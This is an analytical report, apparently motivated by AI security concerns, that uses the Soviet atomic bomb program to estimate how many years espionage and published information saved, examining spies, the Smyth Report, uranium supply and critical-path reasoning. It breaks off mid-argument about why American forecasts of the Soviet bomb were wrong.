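# Nuclear weapons programs as evidence on how much transferred information shortens catch-up

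## What does a first bomb require, and which parts can be passed on as information?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, at the end of the wartime Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and several more states have built a bomb since. Unlike the Americans, all of them knew from the start that a bomb would work. They also had other help, which ranged from an official American history that anyone could buy, through stolen documents and experienced people, to whole plants. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much sooner each country got its bomb as a result.

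People who study the security of AI companies have recently taken up this question. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that stealing the methods behind leading AI models could let a rival make years of progress in less time, if the rival has the chips, data and engineers to use them, but it does not measure the effect. Nuclear weapons are an earlier case of a strategic technology whose methods states stole, gave away and published, and records show when the recipients finished.

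### Material, design, and the industry behind both

A first bomb program has to produce fissile material, design a weapon that uses it, and build the industry and workforce that both jobs depend on.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost entirely an isotope that cannot sustain the explosion, so an enrichment plant has to concentrate the rare isotope that can, uranium-235. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium, and a reprocessing plant then chemically extracts it from the radioactive fuel.

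Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went to these plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending through the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of that, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, for 21%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for 4%. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes from such figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

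A task that costs little can still take a long time, but the ranking has held up. Nearly fifty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, still rated getting the material as the greatest single obstacle for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest way to make one bomb a year, working openly and without international controls, would cost about $200 million. Iraq had spent ten to twenty times as much, partly because it pursued several enrichment technologies at once and tried to hide them all.

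The weapon's design must bring the material together fast enough for a chain reaction to release a great deal of energy before the bomb blows itself apart. The Americans used two designs. The gun type, which destroyed Hiroshima, uses an explosive charge to fire one piece of uranium into another. The implosion type, tested in New Mexico and then dropped on Nagasaki, uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Physicists expected the design work to be easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

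Several thousand is still a small part of the around 130,000 people that Wellerstein gives for the entire project, and somebody had to recruit, train, house and manage them all. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis (2013) lists physicists and fissile material as requirements for a first bomb, but also electronics specialists, processing plants, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. Wartime Germany lacked that second group. Wellerstein argues that its scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but that the country never got from laboratory work to an industrial program.

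Of these jobs, documents can help most with design, because a design is itself a set of drawings, calculations and measurements. Much of this information is available without theft. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore set up in 1964. Young physicists with no weapons background tried to produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to obtain plutonium or run a factory, and nobody built the bomb they designed.

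Documents help much less with producing fissile material. They can tell the recipient which of several processes works, but the recipient still has to mine ore, build plants and generate electricity. The Americans did not know which process would work, so they built three different kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. They also had heavy-water plants built at four sites in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors did not perform. The graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale. A later program that knows what worked can avoid building such backups. Plant and machine specifications also help. According to Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, scientists in Iraq working on centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) drew on a report from 1960.

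Documents help least with building an industry and training a workforce. A textbook helps a student, but becoming an engineer still takes years, and a country without a chemical industry still has to build one.

The US government made a similar judgment about what was safe to release. Days after the bombing of Japan, it published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Wellerstein explains that the report was heavy on physics because physicists everywhere already knew much of that physics. It left out most of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the details of the production plants, which were the hard part.

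### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Even a complete set of papers leaves out some of what its writers know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, held that "we can know more than we can tell." The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most riders cannot explain how they keep their balance, and children learn by trying and falling until they can ride, not by reading instructions.

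In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) and his co-author on one chapter, Graham Spinardi, applied the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. In their account, explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and send, such as designs, reports and computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by working with those who have it, or through their own practice. In this report, *transferred information* means explicit knowledge that a program gets from a more advanced one through theft, a gift or a publication.

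The definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that nobody *can* write down and knowledge that nobody happened to write down. Carrigan reports that Iranian centrifuges kept breaking until the engineers realized that the technicians assembling them had to wear gloves. One line in a manual would have prevented this. The amount of tacit knowledge a recipient lacks therefore depends partly on how thorough the documents are. It also changes with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, which at first worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy.

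Dennis expects a weapons program that lacks tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error, and finish later, but he does not think the lack stops it. He draws on programs that had a design and still struggled. If he is right, missing tacit knowledge lengthens the schedule, so it matters how one counts the time.

### Counting the time

Take an invented country that starts a bomb program in year 0. In year 3 its spies obtain a rival's papers, and in year 8 it tests a bomb. Its scientists reckon afterwards that they would have needed ten years on their own. Those ten years are the *unaided time*, meaning how long the program would have taken without the transfer. Then:

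time saved = unaided time − actual time = 10 − 8 = 2 years

The *residual delay* is the time the program still needs once it has the information, here 8 − 3 = 5 years. Without the papers, the country would have needed seven more years from that point, so the papers saved it two years.

Time saved is how much sooner the thief got the bomb because of the theft. Residual delay is how long the victim's lead lasted after the theft, and it can be long even when the theft saved a lot of time. "The spies saved them two years" and "they still needed five years" can therefore both be true, although people sometimes present them as contradictory.

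We can calculate the residual delay from the dates, but we can't observe the unaided time, because a program that received help ran only once, with that help. We can estimate the unaided time from participants' accounts or from programs that had less help, but both methods have problems. Scientists have reasons to play down what the spies contributed, and retired spies have reasons to play it up. Comparisons between programs are difficult because no two countries had the same industry, budget or sense of urgency, and the countries that received help may have been unusual to begin with.

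There is also no clean case of an unaided program to compare with. Scientists in every program after August 1945 knew that a bomb was possible, which, as Dennis notes, the Americans had not known for certain. MacKenzie adds that they could learn something from earlier programs about how hard the task was. They could also all read the Smyth Report. "Unaided" can therefore only mean without some particular piece of help, and historians who leave out different pieces will get different figures for the time saved even if they agree on what happened.

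Calculating the time saved by subtraction increases the relative error. Suppose the scientists' estimate of ten years could be wrong by two years either way, an error of 20%. The estimated saving of two years could then be anything from zero to four years, an error of 100%, so small savings are especially hard to tell from none.

Even the actual time a program took depends on the starting date one chooses, since programs seldom have an obvious first day. Dennis dates the start of serious American work to June 1940 and President Roosevelt's initial approval to October 1941. The Manhattan Project and its forerunners took about five years to reach a test counting from 1940, and less than four counting from the approval. The choice affects comparisons of speed between countries, but it doesn't affect the time saved as long as the actual time and the estimated time without transferred information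 start from the same date.

### Why a stolen design may save no time at all

The tasks of a bomb program run in parallel, and the bomb is ready only when the slowest chain of tasks is done. Project managers call that chain the *critical path*. Speeding up work outside it does not finish the bomb any sooner.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs four years to design a weapon and six years to produce the material. It starts both at once, and when both are ready it needs one more year to assemble and test a bomb, so the whole program takes seven years. If its spies bring home a rival's design and cut the design work from four years to two, the program still takes seven years, because the material still takes six years to produce.

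| Help received | Design ready | Material ready | First bomb | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 7 | – |
| Stolen design | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 7 | None |
| Help with material | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Both | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | 3 years |

In the lower rows, help that takes three years off material production brings the bomb forward by only two, because design then becomes the slowest task. The stolen design saves no time by itself, but it saves an extra year for a country that also has help with material. The time a document saves therefore depends on what else the recipient has, and could range from nothing to years.

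Real programs are less rigid than this, so a saving of exactly zero is the extreme case. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, modeled a whole first-weapon project in this way, from uranium ore to final assembly, and let the country shorten critical tasks by putting more resources into them. If a stolen design frees money, or engineers whose skills carry over, the country can move them to the plants and may finish earlier. The tasks also affect one another, since a weapon design that needs less material can be built sooner even if the plants run no faster.

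Some evidence suggests that the extreme case is plausible. For the Hiroshima bomb, the uranium-235 was ready last. The Americans dropped the bomb without ever having tested its design because, according to Dennis, they could not have produced enough uranium-235 for another such weapon before January 1946.

A country that obtains fissile material without producing it skips the longest sequence of tasks, so the time needed for design and assembly determines when its first bomb is ready. Harney and colleagues estimated the schedule for one such case, in which a country acquires stolen enriched uranium metal. MacKenzie, writing when many people feared that material was leaking out of the former Soviet Union, pointed out that if states could buy it, much would depend on exactly what knowledge they needed to turn it into a weapon.

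## What did Soviet spies deliver, and how was it used?

Soviet spies delivered mostly documents. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that they sent about 10,000 pages of technical material. The spies supplied no more than traces of fissile material, so the Soviet Union still had to produce its own. For most of the war, one physicist, Igor Kurchatov, read the documents for the Soviet government, and some of his written assessments survive.

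### The spies and their material

The first important document was a British report. In July 1941 a committee of physicists known as MAUD told the British government that a uranium bomb was possible and might take two or three years. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), says that a copy of the report reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, one of a group of Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union. Most of the later material came from the Manhattan Project and its partners in Canada. In the table, "isotope separation" means uranium enrichment.

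| Kind of material | What arrived | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Two separate accounts of the implosion bomb, and details of some of its parts | Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, perhaps Oscar Seborer |
| Isotope separation | Reports on enrichment methods, designs and layouts of the Oak Ridge plants | Fuchs, Hall, Russell McNutt, George Koval |
| Reactors and plutonium | Properties of plutonium, ways of producing it, data on the Canadian reactor at Chalk River | Fuchs, Alan Nunn May, Koval, a source whom historians have not identified |
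| Physical samples | A speck of uranium-235, part of the implosion bomb's trigger | May, Greenglass |

Fuchs was the most valuable of the spies. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project as a theoretical physicist, and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, nobody there understood the implosion bomb better, because he was one of its main developers. He had also helped design the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers. In June 1945, a month before the Americans tested the plutonium bomb, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he told his courier in September how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

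Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos who approached the Soviets in 1944 at 19, supplied the second account of the bomb. Greenglass, an Army machinist, saw much less of the project, but he made models of the explosive lenses, the charges that squeeze the core (Klehr and Haynes, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, 2019).

The public learned about Koval and Seborer much later. Vladimir Putin named Koval as a Soviet agent in 2007, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's profile of Koval explains that his radiation safety job gave him free access to a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which made polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction. A CIA book review (2021) reports that Koval's biographer credits him with supplying plant layouts and production methods that spared the Soviets costly experiments. That assessment draws on records and histories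 from the GRU, the military intelligence service that employed Koval and had reason to praise him.

Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer in 2019 from FBI files. In 1955 a lawyer who had acted as his go-between told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb." But a 1947 Soviet intelligence message described his group as hardly used. At Los Alamos he worked on the bomb's firing circuits, and the laboratory's own historians think he had only a limited view of the rest. He probably added little to what Fuchs had sent, although Klehr and Haynes suspect he had been reporting to the GRU as well.

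These names took sixty or seventy years to come out, so the table may still be incomplete. Some published accounts are also deliberately false. In the early 1990s, KGB officers wrote about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus." Klehr and Haynes consider him an invention to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

The spies obtained much less information about manufacturing. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996) describes a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans attended by Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in wartime London. His service had connections at Hanford and Oak Ridge, but he said it was virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication. Soviet chemists had a reprocessing method from one of their own institutes, but it performed far worse than predicted, and they had to redevelop the whole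 process from scratch.

### Four years of reports and a small laboratory

Roosevelt heard the MAUD committee's findings in October 1941, the same month the report reached Moscow. He told his science adviser to explore the idea, while the Soviet leadership did nothing.

Holloway gives two reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help against it. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also received the reports and thought they looked too good and might be a trap. In a letter that appears in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a KGB officer recalled that Beria feared the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on something with no future. Stalin had the same suspicion, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001). The suspicion was understandable, because a bomb program would be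 expensive and in 1941 nobody had shown that a bomb would work.

In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. It started slowly. According to a February 1943 progress report in the Wilson Center's digital archive, the scientists had a laboratory, but an experimental unit for separating uranium-235, which Stalin's order had required by 1 January, still existed only as a draft. In April 1944 the project's main laboratory had a staff of 74, including 25 scientists, according to Shamberg.

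Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first saw the stolen papers in late 1942. His assessments are some of the best evidence of what the papers changed, because he wrote them at the time, before anyone was arguing over credit for the Soviet bomb. They are not neutral, since he wanted more support from the men who controlled both the spies and the budget, but in them he says specifically what he learned.

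According to Holloway, Kurchatov concluded after reading the MAUD report that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had written the report.

The papers also changed Kurchatov's mind about how to enrich uranium. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes a 14-page memorandum in which he called the material on isotope separation the most valuable part. Soviet scientists had thought centrifuges were much better than other methods and had worked only on those. Kurchatov wrote that he had not expected the papers to present diffusion through a membrane as the only sensible choice. A few pages redirected this research, but the Soviets still had to build the plant, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

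The Soviets knew even less about plutonium, because they had no samples to study. Reed and Kramish report that they received detailed information about its properties in the first half of 1943, and that plutonium soon became the project's preferred route. Fuchs later added that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously. The neutrons they release would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, so a plutonium bomb needs implosion. Los Alamos had discovered this only in 1944 and had to drop its plutonium gun. Kurchatov learned of it before he had any plutonium to measure. Spies also warned him that a reactor's waste products can absorb so many neutrons that the reactor shuts down.

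Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, who supervised the project day to day, that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem."

He and his colleagues could use such material because they already knew the field. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, but the German invasion prevented the publication of their paper. Their calculation built on a method that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain in 1940. Peierls used the same method in a secret memorandum that led the British to set up the MAUD committee, and he later recalled wondering whether he should have published the method.

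None of this persuaded the leadership to spend more. In 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that, despite improvements, the uranium work remained "completely unsatisfactory." In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin to expand it, but Holloway says they wanted only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. By then the war in Europe was over, and Fuchs was already at Los Alamos. The stolen papers had changed what the Soviet scientists worked on, but the group was still small.

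### What the Soviets learned openly

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria with power over whatever the bomb project needed. The following January, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

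Holloway thinks the use of the bomb, and the destruction it caused, shocked Stalin into a crash program. Stalin knew about the American project before Hiroshima, so learning of it can't explain the change. Soviet agents had even reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July; the test took place on 16 July. The end of the fighting in Europe can't explain the change either, since the request in May was so modest. If Holloway is right, public news of the bombing did more to get the project money and workers than four years of secret reports. Hiroshima also ended Beria's old worry that the whole idea might be an American trick.

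The Soviets could also read the Smyth Report. Reed and Kramish write that Soviet presses had printed tens of thousands of translated copies by the end of 1945, and that the project's scientists used the report as a textbook. The historian Michael Gordin describes it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers joining the work.

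Kurchatov and Khariton already knew much more than the Smyth Report contained, so its value was to the people below them. Only a few people could see the stolen papers, but a manager could hand the report to any chemist or engineer. Liya Sokhina was a chemist who extracted plutonium at the main production site in the Urals. At the reunion that Reed and Kramish attended, she said that American secrets and the Smyth Report had both helped, but that Soviet scientists had to do the hard and dangerous work of producing plutonium.

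Americans argued over whether publishing the report had been a mistake. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved it partly to make clear what the project's former employees could and could not discuss. He thought only the most technical secrets mattered. His critics replied that even a general outline would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Neither side knew how much information Soviet spies had already taken. Because the Soviets had that information too, it is hard to say how much the report helped them by itself.

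### Copying the American bomb

The Special Committee organized the use of intelligence as well as plant construction. Its founding decree directed Beria to obtain more complete technical and economic information on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. According to Shamberg, the committee set up a separate office, Bureau No. 2, in September 1945 to translate and process the intelligence documents.

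Kurchatov then followed the Manhattan Project in pursuing plutonium and uranium-235 at the same time. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier. Plutonium was ready first, so the project needed the implosion design, which Fuchs and Hall had described.

Khariton, who led the bomb's design, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Fear also played a part. Reed and Kramish write that the penalty for failure was execution. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had listed the punishment each of them would receive if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he takes the story as a sign of what they thought was at stake. Under those conditions, a proven design was much more attractive than a better but untested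 one.

The Soviets could also design bombs of their own. In September 1951, two years after testing the copy, the same laboratory tested a Soviet design that was smaller and lighter and had about twice the yield. The stolen design may therefore have mattered more because it reduced the risk that the first Soviet test would fail than because it gave the Soviets something they could not have invented.

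The intelligence could help only if it was genuine, so having two sources mattered. Fuchs and Hall each described the implosion bomb, and neither knew that the other was a spy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beria thought there was a one in five chance that each man was passing on planted material. If the two risks were independent, the chance that both were doing so would be one in 25. Two honest spies were also unlikely to make the same mistake, so a detail in both accounts was probably right.

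The risks were not fully independent, however. If American counterintelligence had discovered both men, it could have fed them the same false design. Even with two matching descriptions, the scientists had to do their own experiments to find out whether a copy made from Soviet materials, in Soviet workshops, would explode.

### Checking what the spies had sent

In a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books, Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, highlighted a finding from Holloway's history of the Soviet project. Khariton and his colleagues had to check everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was completely reliable. They had to work out how the explosives behaved and how the new metals responded to pressure and interacted with neutrons, all of which the Americans had already studied.

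Secrecy also led scientists to repeat work, because Kurchatov could not tell most of them that the spy reports existed. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he introduced ideas from the reports by proposing promising lines of research and making suggestions in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. They had to do this even when he already had the answer. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, while others admired his intuition.

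Nobody has a good estimate of how much work checking the design took. It occupied some of the country's best physicists, but it probably did not delay the first test by much. According to Reed and Kramish, there was enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June 1949, and deliveries continued into August. Assembly tests began on 18 August, and the bomb exploded on 29 August. That timetable suggests that the plutonium supply determined the test date, not the time physicists needed to check the design.

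Some of the checking also proved useful later. At the reunion, the physicist Lev Altshuler linked the success of the 1951 bomb to the laboratory's measurements of how materials behave under compression, a subject the team had to study to check the American design. A team that had only followed the drawings would have had less knowledge to build on.

Few people saw the intelligence, so the memories of those who worked on the bomb are a poor guide to how much it helped. Speakers at the reunion repeatedly said they had received no help from foreign intelligence, and Reed and Kramish ask how they could have known. A physicist who followed up one of Kurchatov's suggestions in 1946 could honestly remember solving the problem alone if he didn't know the suggestion came from intelligence. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, Mark Kramer, who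 directs Cold War studies at Harvard, argues that espionage steered Soviet weapon scientists away from false leads and helped them much more than they were willing to admit.

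## How many years did espionage save the Soviet Union?

Published estimates range from no time at all to ten years, and most fall between one year and three. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), compiled by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the year after Fuchs confessed, gives the earliest official figure. It also quotes William Laurence, a New York Times science writer who had visited Los Alamos during the war. Holloway's figure, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), has the most historical research behind it. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign for arms control, published a similar figure the same year. Shamberg reports a Russian figure, as well as statements by Khariton that don't give a number of years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the spies saved any time.

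| Who | Date | What the estimate covers | Basis | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's colleagues at Los Alamos, according to Laurence | 1950–51 | Fuchs | Opinion | At least 1 year |
| Laurence | 1950–51 | Fuchs | Opinion | 3 to 10 years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | Fuchs and three others | Judgment, by analogy with the American project | At least 18 months |
| Holloway | 1994 | All intelligence about the American bomb | Judgment, citing "the best estimates" | 2 to 3 years |
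| Federation of American Scientists | 1994 | All the atomic spies | "Some estimates," unnamed | About 2 years |
| Russian publications, according to Shamberg | 1990s | The American design | Not given | 1 year |
| Khariton | 1990s | The American design | Memory | No figure; copying delayed a better Soviet design |
| Gordin | 2009 | All the spies' data | Argument from the work of checking | Perhaps none, but much less uncertainty |

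All of these estimates are judgments. None appears to come from listing the project's tasks and recalculating the finishing date without the stolen information.

### Where the figures come from

The Joint Committee's staff based their estimate of 18 months on the reverse case. They wrote that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would probably be at least 18 months further ahead. They credited the Soviet Union with the same gain. Much of it would have come from avoiding false leads. The Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant before they found that gaseous diffusion was far superior, and gaseous diffusion was the method Fuchs knew.

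This reasoning works only if the Soviets used the information to skip the alternatives, and to a large extent they didn't. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviets pursued every path, as the Americans had. They built both an electromagnetic enrichment plant and a gaseous diffusion plant. Kurchatov built graphite reactors while a separate laboratory developed heavy-water reactors.

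The 18-month estimate also refers to the whole Soviet program in 1951, including its ability to mount an atomic attack, not to the date of the first test. The committee counted four spies, including Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. The staff had no proof that he had spied before then, and nothing he took with him could have sped up a test in August 1949. But they left out Hall, Koval and others not yet publicly known. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low for the first bomb.

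Laurence called his range his "conviction" and gave no reasons for it. The lower figure, which he attributed to Fuchs's former colleagues, may deserve more weight because they knew how hard it had been to design the bomb, though they knew much less about Soviet industry.

Carnegie Quarterly reports that Holloway concluded the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He pointed to the strength of Soviet nuclear research before the war. That is a good reason to think an unaided program would not have taken very long, but it doesn't establish a particular year. People usually convert his dates to a saving of two to three years. Taken literally, the dates run from January 1951 to December 1952, which is 16 to 40 months after the actual test. The low end is below the Joint Committee's minimum.

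The other two figures are even harder to trace. The Federation of American Scientists gave no source for its two-year figure, and its article treated "Perseus," probably a KGB invention, as a real spy. Shamberg attributes the Russian one-year figure to "a number of publications" without naming them. That figure at least refers specifically to the American design rather than to espionage in general.

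Russian scientists and intelligence officers had a stake in the answer, and in the 1990s they argued bitterly over who deserved the credit for the bomb. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, says the dispute was also about a larger issue, whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or the country could only keep up by borrowing from the West. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that intelligence officers, and not physicists, were responsible for the first bomb. But Khariton acknowledged the spies' contribution, telling a Russian newspaper in 1992 that the first bomb was a replica of the American one. Two years later, he and Smirnov called intelligence's role "outstanding" in an article that also endorsed an official statement calling it "subsidiary."

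Gordin doubts that espionage saved much time because Khariton's team repeated so many of the measurements behind Fuchs's description that they may have done nearly as much work as they would have without it. Checking a result usually takes less time than finding it, though, so I would be surprised if the description saved no design time at all.

 

Gordin accepts that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty," and reducing uncertainty also saves some time on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original Soviet design would have been ready on the same day as the copied one but had a one in five chance of failing, and that a failure would have delayed the bomb by a year. The stolen design would then have saved no time in four cases out of five and a year in the fifth, or about two and a half months on average. The scientists feared for their lives if the test failed, so avoiding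 a failure probably mattered more to them than the average time saved.

### The Soviet design of 1951

The laboratory tested an original Soviet design in September 1951, 25 months after it tested the copy of the American one. If the Soviets had had no design to copy and nothing else had changed, they would probably have tested a bomb by then.

Soviet scientists might have tested their own design earlier if they had not been copying the American bomb. Shamberg quotes Khariton and Smirnov as saying that the scientists had to slow work on their own, more efficient design once they decided to use the American one. Experiments on the Soviet design began in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 Altshuler, Zeldovich and two colleagues reported calculations and experiments showing that it was better than the American bomb. The test came about three and a half years after the first experiments.

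A team with no design to copy would have started designing its own bomb sooner. The government founded the weapons laboratory at Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, in April 1946, and its research laboratories began work in the spring of 1947. Adding three and a half years to those dates gives a first test in autumn 1949 or autumn 1950. By this estimate, the stolen design saved between almost nothing and about a year.

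The later date is more realistic. Without Fuchs's information, Kurchatov would probably not have learned that a plutonium bomb needs implosion until he had enough plutonium of his own to study, and his experimental reactor did not start until December 1946.

Three and a half years could also be too little or too much time to add. The designers of the 1951 bomb had learned how materials behave under compression partly by checking the American design, so a team without that design might have needed longer. But the designers also had to divide their time between two bombs, and they were trying to make theirs lighter and more powerful than the American one. A team that only needed a working bomb might have taken less time. There is no good way to tell which error is larger. Even so, it is hard to justify an estimate of much more than two years saved by the design alone.

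### Uranium and plutonium

The other check is the supply of material. The dates below come mostly from Peierls's review in The New York Review of Books, but the date when there was enough plutonium comes from Reed and Kramish's account.

| Stage | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining uranium and building an experimental reactor | August 1945 | December 1946 | 16 |
| Building a reactor to produce plutonium | December 1946 | June 1948 | 18 |
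| Producing enough plutonium for a bomb | June 1948 | June 1949 | 12 |
| Final assembly and test | June 1949 | August 1949 | 2 |

Getting enough plutonium took 46 of the 48 months. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved all their problems with the copy by January 1949, about five months before there was enough plutonium. Finishing the design earlier would therefore not have produced a bomb any sooner.

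Finishing the design later would still have delayed the test. If the Russian claim is right that the American design saved a year of work, the design would otherwise have been ready in January 1950, seven months after the plutonium was ready in June 1949. That would have postponed the test by about seven months. The delay would probably have been longer, because the team spent part of the five months before the plutonium was ready testing components. Saving a year of design work would therefore have brought the test forward by roughly seven to twelve months.

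Uranium was the main problem for the first 16 months. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. The mines in Central Asia had employed only 565 people that April, according to Shamberg, and donkeys and camels carried ore out of the Pamir Mountains. Kurchatov's experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium metal, which the domestic mines could not supply.

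In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Khariton later told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, this had saved them a year on the reactor. The remark is third-hand, but if it is accurate, this one find saved about as much time as the whole American bomb design did by the Russian estimate. American troops had already removed about ten times as much uranium from an area that was due to become part of the Soviet zone. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

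The shortage of uranium and heavy water limits how much time the wartime reports could have saved. Peierls explains that a heavy-water reactor would have had to wait for heavy water, and a graphite reactor needed far more uranium than Kurchatov could get. Kurchatov had been designing a reactor since 1943, but he could not finish it until he had the materials, in December 1946.

Once he had them, information about reactors could help more. The Soviets couldn't test a bomb until they had enough plutonium, so any month that the spies' reports took off the work on the production reactor brought the test a month closer. None of the estimates in the first table separates this saving from the rest, but a comparison with the Americans suggests that it wasn't dramatic. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first chain reaction, in December 1942, to their first test, and the Soviets took 32.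 The stolen information may still have made up for some of the Soviets' disadvantages, since they were working in a country that the war had devastated.

Many of the delays came in operating the plants. Holloway recalled in 2018 that the Soviets had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. The stoppage must have been shorter, since the reactor started in June 1948 and had produced enough plutonium for a bomb a year later. Extracting the plutonium was also difficult, and the spies provided little help with it.

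The spies may have saved more time by steering Kurchatov toward plutonium. Uranium enrichment went badly even with stolen plant data. The gaseous diffusion plant started up in 1948, but its machinery kept breaking down and it could not enrich the uranium enough for a bomb. The project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If it had relied on uranium alone, the first bomb would have been ready roughly two years later.

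The Smyth Report publicly described the plutonium route to a bomb in August 1945, so Kurchatov did not need spies to learn about it after that. Secret reports had told him about it about two years earlier, when he had very little uranium to work with. That probably saved some months of reactor design but is unlikely to have saved two years. The stolen enrichment data did not bring forward the first bomb, because plutonium was ready before enriched uranium.

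The time saved on design can't simply be added to the time saved on material, because the two jobs ran in parallel. A total saving of between half a year and two years fits these dates best, and Laurence's estimate of ten years is not credible. By the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had plutonium, highly enriched uranium and a tested design of its own. A saving of three years would mean that without espionage it would still have lacked at least one of these well into 1952. That is possible, because espionage had contributed to all three, but the dates provide no evidence for it.

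### Why the American forecasts don't help

The Soviet bomb came much sooner than many people in Washington had expected, but espionage may not explain the difference. In a foreword to Shamberg's history, Colonel Raymond Franck writes that early American policy toward the Soviet Union was based on the assumption that it was about a decade away from a usable bomb. The test came at least five years sooner than the West would have liked.

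But a forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

forecast date − actual date = (forecast date − unaided date) + (unaided date − actual date)

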